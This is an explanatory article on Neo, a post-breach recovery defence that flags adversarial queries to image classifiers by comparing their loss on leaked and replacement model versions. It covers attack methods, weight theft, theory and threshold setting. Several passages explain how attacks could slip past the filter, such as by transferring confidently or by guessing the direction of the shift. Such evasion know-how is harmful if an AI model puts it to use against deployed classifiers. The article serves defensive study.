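# Detecting adversarial queries by comparing loss across model versions

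## What problem does comparing losses across model versions solve?

Comparing loss across model versions is a way to detect adversarial queries, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel them. It applies only when an attacker has obtained a copy of the classifier and the owner has replaced it with a new version. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding et al., 2022) proposed the method as part of Neo, a system that trains a replacement for each leaked model and filters the queries sent to the replacement. The filter runs every query through the replacement and the leaked models, and flags the query if its loss is much lower on a leaked model than on the replacement.

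### Classifiers, loss and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. A dermatology classifier, for example, might take a photograph of skin and choose among seven types of lesion. It computes a probability for each label and outputs the most probable one. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that the developer sets by training the model on many labelled photographs. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the probabilities agree well with the labels.

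Loss measures that agreement. For a given input and label, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the label. If the dermatology classifier gives a photograph of a melanoma a probability of 0.90 for "melanoma" and 0.02 for "mole", its loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11, for "melanoma" and −ln 0.02, or about 3.91, for "mole". A low loss means that the input fits the label well, whether or not the label is true. The developer trains the model by changing its weights to lower the loss on true labels, but an attacker can lower the loss on a false label by changing only the picture.

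The result is an adversarial example. The attacker adds a small change δ to an input x so that the model labels x + δ differently from x. On the melanoma photograph, δ might be a faint speckle that no doctor would notice but that raises the probability of "mole" from 0.02 to 0.98, which lowers the loss for "mole" to 0.02. This attack is targeted because the attacker chose "mole" in advance. An untargeted attacker would accept any label except "melanoma".

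How easily an attacker can find such a speckle depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can calculate, for every pixel of the photograph, whether brightening or darkening it lowers the loss for "mole". An attacker with black-box access can only upload photographs to the clinic's service and read its answers. Shan and colleagues consider black-box attacks the weaker threat, and one that existing defences already handle reasonably well.

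Their tests use three white-box attacks:

- PGD (projected gradient descent) lowers the loss for the target label in many small steps while keeping the change to every pixel under a fixed limit.
- CW, which takes its name from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, minimises the overall size of the change and the loss for the target label together.
- EAD (elastic-net attack) is a variant of CW that measures the size of the change by a weighted mix of two norms, the sum of the absolute pixel changes and their Euclidean length.

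An adversarial example often works on models other than the one it was built on, which researchers call transfer. Suppose a developer separately trained a second dermatology classifier, and it gives the speckled photograph of a melanoma a probability of 0.70 for "mole". The attack has transferred, even though the attacker never saw the second model's weights.

### Why a new model does not repair a leak

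A company that discovers a leak can retire the leaked version and train another. This is practical for some services, such as face recognition, where the operator can pay for new photographs and start from scratch. Medical data may take too long to obtain, because each image has to show a specific pathology, be de-identified under privacy law, and then be annotated by certified specialists. Shan and colleagues cite HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions that took 20 years to collect at two sites in Austria and Australia. They also cite the Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of genomic and image data that had taken 17 years and cost $500 million.

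The remaining option is to train the new model on the old data, which makes transfer the main difficulty. Two models trained on the same task and examples learn similar boundaries between the labels, so a speckle that pushes a photograph across the boundary in one tends to do the same in the other. Changing the architecture or the training settings reduces transfer but doesn't eliminate it. Even new data wouldn't fully prevent it, since earlier work that Shan and colleagues cite found transfer between models with different training sets.

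In the team's experiments on four image-classification tasks, attacks built on leaked versions succeeded against those versions 97.2% of the time on average. With the filter switched off, they still succeeded against the replacements 86.6% of the time. The team had trained these replacements on extra data chosen to make them differ from the leaked versions, so there is little reason to expect an owner who simply retrains on the original data to do better.

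General-purpose defences do not adequately protect a leaked model, according to a 2022 assessment by Shan and colleagues. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, requires a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no change to an input below a certain size can alter its label, but that size is small and the methods do not scale to large networks. Black-box defences depend on the attacker not knowing the model's weights, which is no longer the case after a leak.

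Shan and colleagues therefore define a separate task, post-breach recovery, as restoring the service so that it answers ordinary queries accurately and resists attacks built on anything that has already leaked. They accept that many attacks will transfer to the replacement model and try to detect them as they arrive.

### Evidence that weights leak

The approach assumes that attackers can obtain model weights. A recent server-side case is Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company confirmed in November 2026 that a breach in early October had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. In Taiwan, 林 (2026) reported in *警惕AI資安風險* that the incomplete models were model weights.

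The case shows only that intruders can reach customers' weights in the systems of a large commercial host. Incomplete weights may not run as a working classifier, and neither report mentions adversarial examples. 林 connects the intrusion with criminals who resell stolen access to language models, and reselling access does not require adversarial examples.

Models inside phones and other devices are more exposed, because anyone can download the app or buy the device. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, surveyed the ways of extracting them. In one 2019 study they cover, researchers unpacked 16,500 Android apps and recovered 211 deep-learning models. A later study of three app stores found that 34% to 76% of the models, depending on the store, had no protection. Encrypting the model file stops this kind of bulk extraction, but the device has to decrypt the model to run it, which leaves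 a readable copy in memory.

*Achieving Zen*, a February 2026 security symposium paper by Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, describes a forensic tool that works from that copy. The tool recovers the weights and the program code around them from a snapshot of a running system's memory. The team used it to rebuild working versions of 21 kinds of vision and language model. One of their examples is an object-recognition model on a drone. After rebuilding the model, they generated adversarial examples that succeeded against it 82.3% of the time. They designed the tool for investigators, and it needs a complete and undamaged memory snapshot, so the result suggests what a capable attacker could do but doesn't estimate how often such attacks happen.

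### What the attacker has and what the owner has

Whether a filter can work after a leak depends on what the attacker knows. Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who breaks in repeatedly and, after the i-th breach, has white-box access to all i leaked versions and the filters that ran with them. The first version had no filter because nothing had leaked before it. The attacker can build an adversarial example using any one of the leaked versions or several together.

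The attacker also has a small dataset from the same source as the training data. In the experiments, it amounts to 10% of the original training set. CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so the attacker has 5,000. A dataset this small is not enough to train a good model from scratch for most of the tasks tested, though it may be enough to modify a stolen one.

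The attacker can query the replacement version only a limited number of times, and sees the labels it returns but not its weights. With enough queries, an attacker could train an imitation of the replacement and build attacks on that, which would remove the mismatch that the filter detects. Shan and colleagues rely on other server-side defences to stop this attack and do not test it against the replacement.

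The owner has the full training data, the model architecture, and the computing power to train new versions, but does not know which attack method to expect. After each recovery, the owner moves the training data to a secure offline server, so that a further breach exposes the deployed system but not the data used to train the next version.

Two of the remaining assumptions are easier to doubt. The first is that the service is proprietary, so the attacker cannot find a closely similar model elsewhere. But Oygenblik and colleagues note that developers often build proprietary models by extending open-source ones. If an attack built on the original open-source model also transfers to the replacement, it may not fit any leaked version unusually well, and comparing against the leaked versions could miss it.

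The other assumption is that the owner knows about the leak. Until someone detects a breach, the owner has no reason to retire the model or compare anything with it. The Fireworks case shows how long the delay can be. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that the company discovered the intrusion on 6 October. According to 林, its first notice said that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. An update on 9 November listed incomplete models. A customer who relied on the first notice would have kept running an exposed model for about a month.

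However, Shan and colleagues suggest that an owner could act without proof of theft, using indirect evidence such as a warning from an intrusion-detection system or traces of attacks in the server logs. Retiring a version on mere suspicion requires training a new one and running the filter, which takes extra computation, but the owner loses no protection if the suspicion is wrong.

The setting also excludes most models that run on phones. Comparing losses helps only while the attacker doesn't have the replacement model's weights, and an app that ships the replacement to every user also gives those weights to the attacker.

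### Thresholds, false positives and ROC curves

This kind of filter scores each query, giving higher scores to more suspicious ones. The owner chooses a threshold and flags every query that scores at or above it. The filter success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags.

Suppose four ordinary lesion photographs score 0.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two adversarial ones score 0.5 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.4, the filter flags both adversarial photographs and one of the four ordinary ones, for a success rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers the false positive rate to zero, but the filter then catches only one of the two attacks. No threshold classifies all six correctly, because one ordinary photograph scores higher (0.6) than one adversarial photograph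 (0.5).

Even a low false positive rate can be a burden, because attacks are rare in most services. If a clinic receives 10,000 photographs a week and ten of them are adversarial, a filter with a 5% false positive rate will flag about 500 ordinary photographs. Even if the filter caught all ten attacks, about 98% of the photographs it flagged would be ordinary. With a 1% false positive rate, it would still flag about 100 ordinary photographs a week.

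To compare filters without settling on one threshold, researchers plot the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which shows the success rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. In the example above, the adversarial photograph scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. A filter that scored queries at random would get 0.5, and one that separated the two groups completely would get 1.

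The AUC covers every threshold, including ones no service would use, such as those that flag half of all ordinary queries. Two filters with nearly the same AUC can therefore differ a good deal in the share of attacks they catch at a false positive rate of 1%. So Shan and colleagues also report the success rate at fixed false positive rates, usually 5%, and they use 5% when counting how many successive leaks a service can recover from.

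## Why is an attack's loss lower on the model it was built on?

An attacker looks for a change to the picture that makes the leaked version's loss for the target label as low as possible. The replacement version has a slightly different loss for every picture, so its loss reaches its minimums at slightly different pictures. A picture at a minimum of the leaked version's loss therefore usually has a loss on the replacement that is slightly above the nearest minimum there. Shan and colleagues call this difference the optimality gap, explain it as a kind of overfitting, and prove a simple version of the result for linear models.

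### How the gap arises

For a fixed label, such as "mole", a classifier's loss depends only on the picture. Researchers call this function a loss surface because, for a picture with two pixels, it could be plotted as a landscape whose height is the loss. Training changes the shape of the surface, while an attacker changes the picture to reach a lower point on it.

At each step of a PGD attack, the attacker computes the gradient, the slope of the leaked version's loss with respect to each pixel, and moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough steps, the picture settles near a local minimum, where no small permitted change would lower the loss further. Every gradient comes from the leaked version, so nothing steers the search towards pictures that also have a low loss on the replacement.

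In the melanoma example, the speckled photograph has a loss of 0.02 for "mole" on the leaked version. If the replacement gives "mole" a probability of 0.70, the attack transfers, but its loss there is 0.36, so the loss difference is 0.34. A slightly different speckle might have lowered the replacement's loss to 0.02 too, but the attacker would need the replacement's weights to find it.

With an ordinary photograph of a mole, nobody has searched for a low point in either version's loss. Both versions give the correct label a high probability because the owner trained both to recognise moles. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.94, the losses are 0.05 and 0.06, a difference of 0.01. Shan and colleagues expect a difference close to zero on benign inputs if the two versions have the same architecture and both perform well on the task.

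Strictly speaking, an attack is optimal for a model when no permitted change would lower the model's loss for the target label any further. To check this directly, the owner would have to run a new attack on every query and see how much the loss fell. Reading off the loss takes a single pass through the model, and it is a reasonable substitute because it is the quantity that the attacker minimised. (CW and EAD also penalise the size of the change, so they may stop short of the lowest loss available.)

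However, the owner can detect the attack only by comparing each image's loss on the two models. On the leaked version alone, both images have a low loss, 0.05 for the ordinary mole and 0.02 for the speckled melanoma.

### In what sense the attack overfits

A model overfits when it matches the peculiarities of its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. In an attack, the model stays fixed and the attacker adjusts the picture, so the leaked version acts as the training data and its replacement as the held-out test.

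*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formalises this analogy. An adversarial example's empirical risk is its average loss over the models the attacker holds, and its population risk is its expected loss over all the models that the training process might produce. The attack is untargeted, so the attacker wants a high loss on the true label. The paper defines the transferability error as how far an example's population risk falls below the highest achievable with a change of the same size, and proves that this error is at most twice the largest difference between the two risks. After a single leak, the attacker has only one model from which to estimate how the whole population behaves.

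Neo fits this picture fairly well, because the owner trains every version by the same procedure with different, randomly chosen extra data. This supports an argument, which Shan and colleagues do not make, that the gap can't be negative on average. Suppose an attacker builds one attack on version F and another on version G, using the same photograph, target label and size limit. If both searches find the lowest loss available, F's loss on its own attack is no higher than its loss on G's attack. Because the versions come from the same population, F's loss on G's attack is, on average, the same as G's loss on F's attack. An attack built on F therefore has, on average, at least as high a loss on G as on F.

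This argument holds for loss surfaces of any shape, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is, and real searches may miss the lowest point. It also applies only to the average over all attacks, whereas the filter has to catch the ones that transfer.

An attack partly fits fine details specific to the model it was built on. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that small local oscillations in that source model's loss surface are one reason attacks fail to transfer to other models. Averaging the source model's gradient over many samples smooths out some of the oscillation, and the paper found that the averaged gradient was closer in direction to the target model's gradient than the raw one was, as measured by cosine similarity.

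The shape of the loss minimum also matters. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on how badly an attack can do on unseen models. The limit depends on the attack's loss on the models used to build it, how sharp the minimum is, and how much those models differ from the target.

An attack's loss rises less on the replacement if the attack sits in a broad, flat dip rather than a sharp one. Suppose the loss near a minimum rises as c times the squared distance from the bottom, so a larger c means a sharper dip, and the replacement's dip has the same shape but lies 0.4 units away. An attack at the bottom of the leaked version's dip then has an extra loss of 0.16 on the replacement if c is 1, and 0.64 if c is 4.

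Zheng and colleagues built an attack called DRAP that looks for flat minima across several different models, and they report higher success rates than for 23 earlier attacks. They designed it to improve transfer rather than to evade a loss comparison, but a flatter minimum should also mean a smaller optimality gap.

### A proof for two straight lines

Theorem 6.1 of Shan and colleagues gives the size of the gap in a very simple case. They treat each model as linear near the attack input x′, with a score of ax′ + b. The target label is a number y, and the loss is the squared error, (score − y)². The leaked model F and the replacement G have the same slope a, but their intercepts b differ by D, with G's assumed to be higher.

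Let r be the attack's residual on F, meaning its score minus y. Its loss on F is r². Its score on G is higher by D, so its loss on G is (r + D)². The gap in squared loss is therefore

(r + D)² − r² = D(D + 2r).

The attacker has pushed the loss on F below some small value γ, so r lies between −√γ and +√γ. Shan and colleagues assume that every value in this range is equally likely. The gap grows with r, so it is smallest at r = −√γ, where it equals D(D − 2√γ).

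To find the gap that a share p of attacks exceed, start at the top of the range and move down by a fraction p of its width, which is 2√γ. This gives r = √γ − 2√γp. Substituting it into the formula for the gap gives the theorem's bound:

T = D(D + 2√γ − 4√γp).

For the proof, Shan and colleagues also say that the attack transfers if its loss on G is below a second value, γ′, which is much larger than γ because the attacker did not optimise on G.

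If γ = 0.01, γ′ = 0.25 and D = 0.4, the residual lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The loss on the replacement then lies between 0.09 and 0.25, so all the attacks transfer. The gap ranges from 0.08 to 0.24. For p = 0.95, the formula gives T = 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.2 − 0.38) = 0.088, so 95% of attacks have a gap larger than 0.088. This matches the paper's example, in which T is 8.8γ when γ′ is 25 times γ. If benign inputs have gaps smaller than 0.088, comparing losses separates them from at least 95% of the attacks.

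### Where the proof is weak

The size of the gap depends heavily on D. The paper works through only the example above, but the same formulas give results for other values of D, again with γ = 0.01 and γ′ = 0.25.

| Intercept difference D | Smallest gap | Attacks with a positive gap | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.010 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.15 | −0.0075 | 87.5% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
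| 0.40 | 0.080 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 0.1125 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.55 | 0.1925 | 100% | 25% |

The gap is certain to be positive only if D is greater than 2√γ, which is 0.2 here. At D = 0.15, one attack in eight has a lower loss on the replacement than on the model it was built on. For example, an attack with a residual of −0.1 has a loss of 0.01 on the leaked version. The replacement adds 0.15 to the score, which changes the residual to 0.05 and the loss to 0.0025. The theorem still holds, but T can be negative, and a filter can't use a negative bound.

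Shan and colleagues make a mistake at the other end of the range. In the first case of the theorem, they conclude that the attack does not transfer once D exceeds √γ′ − √γ, which is 0.4 in this example. But at D = 0.45, attacks with a residual of 0.05 or less still transfer, and three quarters of attacks have a residual that small.

The proof compares two intervals, the inputs with a loss below γ on F and the inputs with a loss below γ′ on G. Once D passes 0.4, part of the first interval lies outside the second, but the two still overlap. Transfer stops completely only when D exceeds √γ′ + √γ, or 0.6. This only slightly weakens the case for the filter, because the attacks that still transfer at D = 0.45 all have gaps of at least 0.1125. But an owner can't assume that well-separated versions will assign different labels to an attack.

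The uniform residual is a convenient assumption and has not been derived. If the attacker optimised perfectly, r would be zero and the gap would be D², which is positive for any D above zero. In this model, a more thorough attack can therefore be detected more reliably. If the attacker stops early, the gap can be smaller or larger than D², depending on which way the replacement has shifted.

If the attacker knew the direction of the shift and D = 0.4, they could aim for a residual of −0.2 on the leaked version, which would become +0.2 on the replacement. The loss would be 0.04 on both, so the attack would transfer with no gap in loss. If they guessed the wrong direction, the residual on the replacement would be 0.6 and the loss 0.36, too high to transfer. With a single number to adjust, the attacker has an even chance of guessing correctly. In a real model the shift could be in any of a huge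 number of directions, and Shan and colleagues compare the attacker's task to a random guess in a very high-dimensional space.

Squared error also differs from the logarithmic loss that the filter uses, because it penalises a score for being too high as well as too low. A shift in either direction can therefore raise the squared error, whereas a shift towards the target label always lowers the logarithmic loss.

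Suppose a classifier has two labels and the target label leads by 3 on the model's internal score. The target label then has a probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05. If the replacement reduces the lead to 1, the loss rises to 0.31, a difference of 0.26. If the replacement increases the lead to 5, the loss falls to 0.01, a difference of about −0.04. The proof treats the two directions as equivalent, which is correct for squared error but not for logarithmic loss.

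Most attacks cannot have a loss difference much below zero, because their loss on the leaked version is already close to zero and logarithmic loss cannot be negative. Shan and colleagues report that over 97% of PGD adversarial examples reach an output probability of 100% on the leaked versions. For these attacks, the loss difference is essentially the replacement's loss, which is 0.36 if the replacement gives the target label a probability of 0.70 but only 0.01 if it gives 0.99. The comparison therefore depends on the replacement being less certain than the leaked version.

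Finally, the theorem takes D as given. Its two straight lines can describe the models only close to the attack. If they also held at the original benign photograph, the scores would differ by D there too, which conflicts with the assumption that benign losses are nearly identical. The owner has to create D through training, which Neo does by adding a hidden distribution to each version's data.

### When models for the same task have similar slopes

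Shan and colleagues assume equal slopes because F and G share the same benign training data, and attribute the difference in intercepts to the hidden distributions. A real image classifier has a slope for every pixel, so the assumption means that the two models' gradients are identical near the attack.

The gap doesn't depend on this assumption. Suppose two linear models both give a benign photograph a score of 0, and the attacker follows F's gradient until F's score reaches the target of 1. If G's gradient has the same length but a cosine similarity of 0.6 with F's, G's score reaches only 0.6. Its squared loss is 0.16, below the transfer limit of 0.25, so the attack transfers with a gap of 0.16. The models agree exactly on the benign photograph and differ on the attack, which is the pattern the filter relies on. A single pair of lines with equal slopes cannot produce this pattern. The attack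 fails to transfer if the similarity falls below 0.5, and the gap disappears if the similarity reaches 1. This calculation is not in the paper.

*TRS* (2021) proposes a way to train groups of models so that attacks rarely transfer between them. It also derives upper and lower bounds on transfer from the similarity of the models' loss gradients and the smoothness of their loss surfaces. In practice, gradient similarity depends on what the models have in common.

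Attacks can work about equally well on models that differ only in their random seed. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten copies of the ResNet18 network on CIFAR10, changing only the seed. They then looked for a single perturbation that would make 20 images from one class be classified as a chosen other class. The perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on copies that had not been used to find them. Requiring one perturbation to work on 20 images probably discourages overfitting, so an attack tailored to a single image might transfer less well.

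Gupta and colleagues explain the result by arguing that networks trained on similar data with similar losses learn similar mappings from input to output, even if their internal representations differ. For the extreme case of two networks that compute exactly the same function through different representations, they prove that any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs. The optimality gap would then be zero however different the weights were, so a replacement model has to compute a different function near the attack to produce a gap.

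*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) suggests how shared data leads to shared slopes. A network often represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so it must store them in overlapping directions. Changing the evidence for one feature then also affects others, and an attacker can combine many of these side effects to change the predicted label.

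In small linear networks, the team calculated the best perturbation from these overlaps, and attacks found by PGD closely matched it, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.92. Correlations in the training data determine how features overlap, so models trained on similar data tend to have similar weak directions. Transfer between models rose from 5% to 98% as their feature arrangements became more alike, though these figures come from an artificial task. The team describes the mechanism as sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability but not the only cause.

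Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured the effect of each shared characteristic separately in more realistic models, in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six network architectures (backbones), two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. For every ordered pair of detectors, they built attacks on one and tested them on the other. They used AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods, and CW-EOT, a version of CW that optimises the perturbation to survive small rotations, shifts and noise. The table shows how many percentage points each shared characteristic added to the success rate when the others were held fixed.

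| Shared characteristic | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad architecture family | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Every shared characteristic increased transfer under both attacks, but the characteristics ranked differently by effect under each one. Two models can evidently be more alike in the directions one attack uses than in those another uses. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone produces similar local sensitivities, while training on the same data leads different architectures to rely on the same cues. They did not measure gradients to test this.

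Average transfer was low, at 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT, but most pairs of detectors differed in several respects, and none matched in all three. Neo's versions share their architecture, task data and training settings, so it is unsurprising that Shan and colleagues saw far more transfer, at 86.6%.

A shared architecture is not enough for an attack to transfer from one model to another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. PGD attacks built on the ordinary model succeeded against it every time but against the adversarially trained one only 0.4% of the time. Attacks built on the adversarially trained model succeeded against the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. The two models had learned to respond to different features.

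Wang and colleagues also mapped which pixels each classifier was sensitive to. Ordinary classifiers with different architectures had noisy maps that agreed only weakly, whereas the maps of adversarially trained classifiers concentrated on the meaningful parts of the image. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise finds that adversarially trained models rely on the same meaningful regions and so share weaknesses. It also reports that attacks transfer strongly between some ordinarily trained models with closely related architectures, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201.

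The difference is clearest for targeted attacks, the kind used against Neo. When Wang and colleagues built targeted PGD attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50, none succeeded against three other architectures, even with a per-pixel limit of 16/255. The best of the seven methods they tested averaged 11.7% success. The similarity between Neo's versions probably explains much of the gap between this result and Neo's 86.6%, although the two teams also used different datasets and attack settings.

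The hidden distributions further complicate the equal-slope assumption. Shan and colleagues treat them as changing only the intercept, but *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) finds that shifting the training data's distribution makes models' gradients less similar. If hidden distributions have the same effect, a leaked version and its replacement will have similar but unequal slopes near an attack. The gap would then come partly from the difference in slopes and would grow with the distance the attacker moves the picture. The theorem does not capture this because its D is fixed.

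## How does the filter decide whether to flag a query?

The filter works the same way whether the optimality gap comes from a difference in the models' slopes, their intercepts or both, because it uses only the probabilities that the models output. From these it computes a single score for each query, the maximum loss difference. The owner sets the threshold for this score using only ordinary pictures, and so doesn't need to predict the next attack method.

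### From a picture to a score

After i leaks, the server runs i + 1 models: the replacement version and the i leaked ones. Shan and colleagues give this procedure for each query:

1. Run the picture through the replacement and take the label it outputs.
2. Compute the loss for that label on the replacement.
3. Run the picture through every leaked version and compute the loss for the same label.
4. Subtract each leaked version's loss from the replacement's loss, and keep the largest result.
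5. Flag the query if that result is at or above the threshold.

If the score is below the threshold, the service returns the label from step 1. Otherwise it blocks the query and marks it as a possible attack.

The choice of label matters because loss is always computed against a label, and the service doesn't know the true label of an incoming picture. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) describes another loss-based detector with the same problem. That detector uses a substitute called synthetic loss, but the values for benign and adversarial inputs overlap considerably, so it has to transform the losses further to separate them.

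Neo computes the loss using the label that the replacement model outputs. This is usually the true label for an ordinary image and the target label for an attack that transfers, so the filter compares the relevant loss in both cases.

When several versions have leaked, the filter takes the maximum loss difference because the attacker may have used only one of them. Suppose three versions of a clinic's model have leaked, and an attacker uses the second to build a speckled photograph of a melanoma. The replacement model labels it "mole" with a probability of 0.40, while the leaked versions give "mole" 0.35, 1.00 and 0.45. Subtracting each leaked version's loss from the replacement's gives −0.13, 0.92 and 0.12. The maximum is 0.92, but averaging in the two versions the attacker didn't use would lower the result to 0.30.

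### The score as a ratio of probabilities

Because loss is a negative logarithm, the difference between two losses is the logarithm of a ratio. If a leaked version gives the label a probability p_old and the replacement gives it p_new, then

loss difference = −ln p_new − (−ln p_old) = ln(p_old / p_new).

A score of 0.5 means that at least one leaked version gives the label about 1.65 times the probability that the replacement does. With several leaked versions, the score uses the highest of their probabilities.

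A drop of five percentage points therefore produces a small score when both models are confident and a much larger one when neither is. A fall from 0.98 to 0.93 gives a score of 0.05. In a task with many labels, where even the most probable label may have a low probability, a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 gives a score of 0.69.

The table shows five invented queries after a single leak, with an illustrative threshold of 0.5. Shan and colleagues found that benign scores on CIFAR10 centred on zero and did not exceed 0.5, so this threshold would flag very few ordinary pictures. A threshold chosen to flag 5% of them would be lower.

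| Query | Leaked version's probability | Replacement's probability | Loss difference | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benign picture | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | No |
| Hard benign picture | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 | No |
| Attack that barely transfers | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Attack that transfers confidently | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.22 | No |
| Attack that fails to transfer | 0.0001 | 0.70 | −8.85 | No |

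The filter misses the attack that transfers with high confidence. The replacement gives the wrong label a probability of 0.80, so its loss is only 0.22 and the score can't be higher than that. The filter also misses the speckled melanoma from the earlier examples, which scores 0.34 because the wrong label has a probability of 0.98 on the leaked version and 0.70 on the replacement. A threshold of 0.2 would catch both attacks but would also flag more ordinary pictures.

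### The limit set by the replacement's confidence

A probability can't exceed 1, so the score can't exceed −ln p_new, the replacement's loss. Shan and colleagues don't discuss this limit, but it follows from their formula. With a threshold T, the filter can flag a query only if the replacement gives its chosen label a probability of at most e^−T.

With a threshold of 0.5, a query gets through whenever the replacement is more than about 61% confident, whatever the leaked versions output. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises this limit to 82%, and lowering it to 0.05 raises it to 95%.

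The owner can build attacks on the leaked versions and check in advance how confident the replacement is about them. This is harder for the attacker, because the service returns labels without probabilities, so an attack that succeeds with 55% confidence looks the same as one that succeeds with 95%.

The number of labels also limits the score. The replacement always outputs its most probable label. If there are L labels, that label has a probability of at least 1/L, so the score can't exceed ln L. This is 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR10 and 1.95 for the seven types of skin lesion.

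These limits make one published figure hard to interpret. Shan and colleagues report a maximum loss difference of 1.62 for PGD attacks on CIFAR10 after one leak. If they computed this difference for the label the replacement outputs, the replacement typically gave that label a probability of about 20% or less. That would be surprisingly low for a model that classifies 91% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

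The published scores may instead be based on the attacker's target label and include attacks that failed to transfer. The replacement model gives the target label a low probability on these failed attacks, which would raise the average. The scores would then overstate how much the attacks that do transfer differ from ordinary pictures. The replacement model's confidence on the attacks would settle the question, but the paper does not report it.

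### What the leaked version contributes

For most attacks, the score is almost the same as the replacement's loss, so an owner might wonder whether the filter could use that loss alone, without running any old models.

The hard benign picture in the table shows why the replacement's loss alone would not be enough. The replacement gives the picture's label a probability of 0.55, so its loss is 0.60, which is above the threshold. The leaked version gives the label a probability of 0.60, and subtracting its loss of 0.51 lowers the score to 0.09. If the query were an attack with the same probability of 0.55 on the replacement, the leaked version would give the label a probability near 1.00, and the score would stay at about 0.60.

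In practice, the leaked version's loss mostly keeps the filter from flagging ordinary pictures that have high loss on both versions, although Shan and colleagues describe the filter as measuring how far an attack overfits the leaked version. Subtracting that loss can't clear a picture that has high loss only on the replacement. If an ordinary photograph's label gets a probability of 0.95 from the leaked version and 0.55 from the replacement, the difference in loss is about 0.55, and the filter flags it. Training a model twice will produce some disagreements like this by chance, even if the two versions are equally accurate overall.

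### Attacks that fail to transfer

In the last row of the table, the replacement still labels the speckled photograph "melanoma", with a probability of 0.70. The leaked version gives "melanoma" only 0.0001, because the attacker has moved nearly all the probability to "mole". The score is −8.85, so the filter lets the query through and the service returns the correct label.

Shan and colleagues also conclude that the filter does not flag failed attacks, but the inequality they give as the reason is reversed. They write that the loss is higher on the replacement than on the leaked version. This is true for the attacker's target label, "mole", but the filter computes the loss for the label that the replacement outputs, "melanoma", and that loss is lower on the replacement. If their inequality held for "melanoma", the score would be positive and the filter might flag the query.

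After several leaks, a failed attack will often have a score closer to zero. If the attacker used only one leaked version, another leaked version may still give "melanoma" a probability of 0.72. That version's loss difference is 0.03, which becomes the maximum.

An owner who wants to find failed attempts can compare labels instead of losses, since in a failed attempt the leaked version outputs "mole" and the replacement outputs "melanoma". Shan and colleagues suggest this and say such attempts are easy to identify. However, versions also disagree about ordinary pictures. Neo's CIFAR10 models mislabel 8.6% of test pictures on average, so two of them would disagree on about 17% if they never mislabeled the same picture.

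The real disagreement rate is probably much lower, because the versions learn from the same task data and should share many of their mistakes. But if a clinic receives 10,000 photographs a week, even a 3% rate would produce 300 false alarms. Disagreements may be worth logging, since a sudden increase could indicate an attack, but a single disagreement is a weak reason to block a query.

An attack can also cause harm without producing the label the attacker wanted. Suppose the replacement labels the speckled melanoma as a third type of lesion, neither "melanoma" nor "mole". The leaked version probably gives that label a low probability too, so the score is negative and the wrong answer reaches the user. Shan and colleagues consider only targeted attacks, so this would count as a failed attack in their experiments.

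### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, Shan and colleagues run known benign images from a validation set through all the model versions and compute a score for each image. For a false positive rate of 5%, they use the 95th percentile of these scores. With 1,000 validation images, about 50 would score at or above the threshold.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa et al., 2025) gives a slightly more careful version of the rule for a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a model's internal layers. The detector sorts n benign scores from lowest to highest and uses the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the desired false positive rate. It flags only scores strictly above that threshold. The rule doesn't depend on what the score measures, so an owner could also use it for loss differences.

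With 1,000 photographs and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 951st score. If future benign queries come from the same source as the validation photographs, a new query's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible positions in the ranking. The filter flags the query only if its score is in one of the top 50 positions, so the chance of a false positive is just under 5%.

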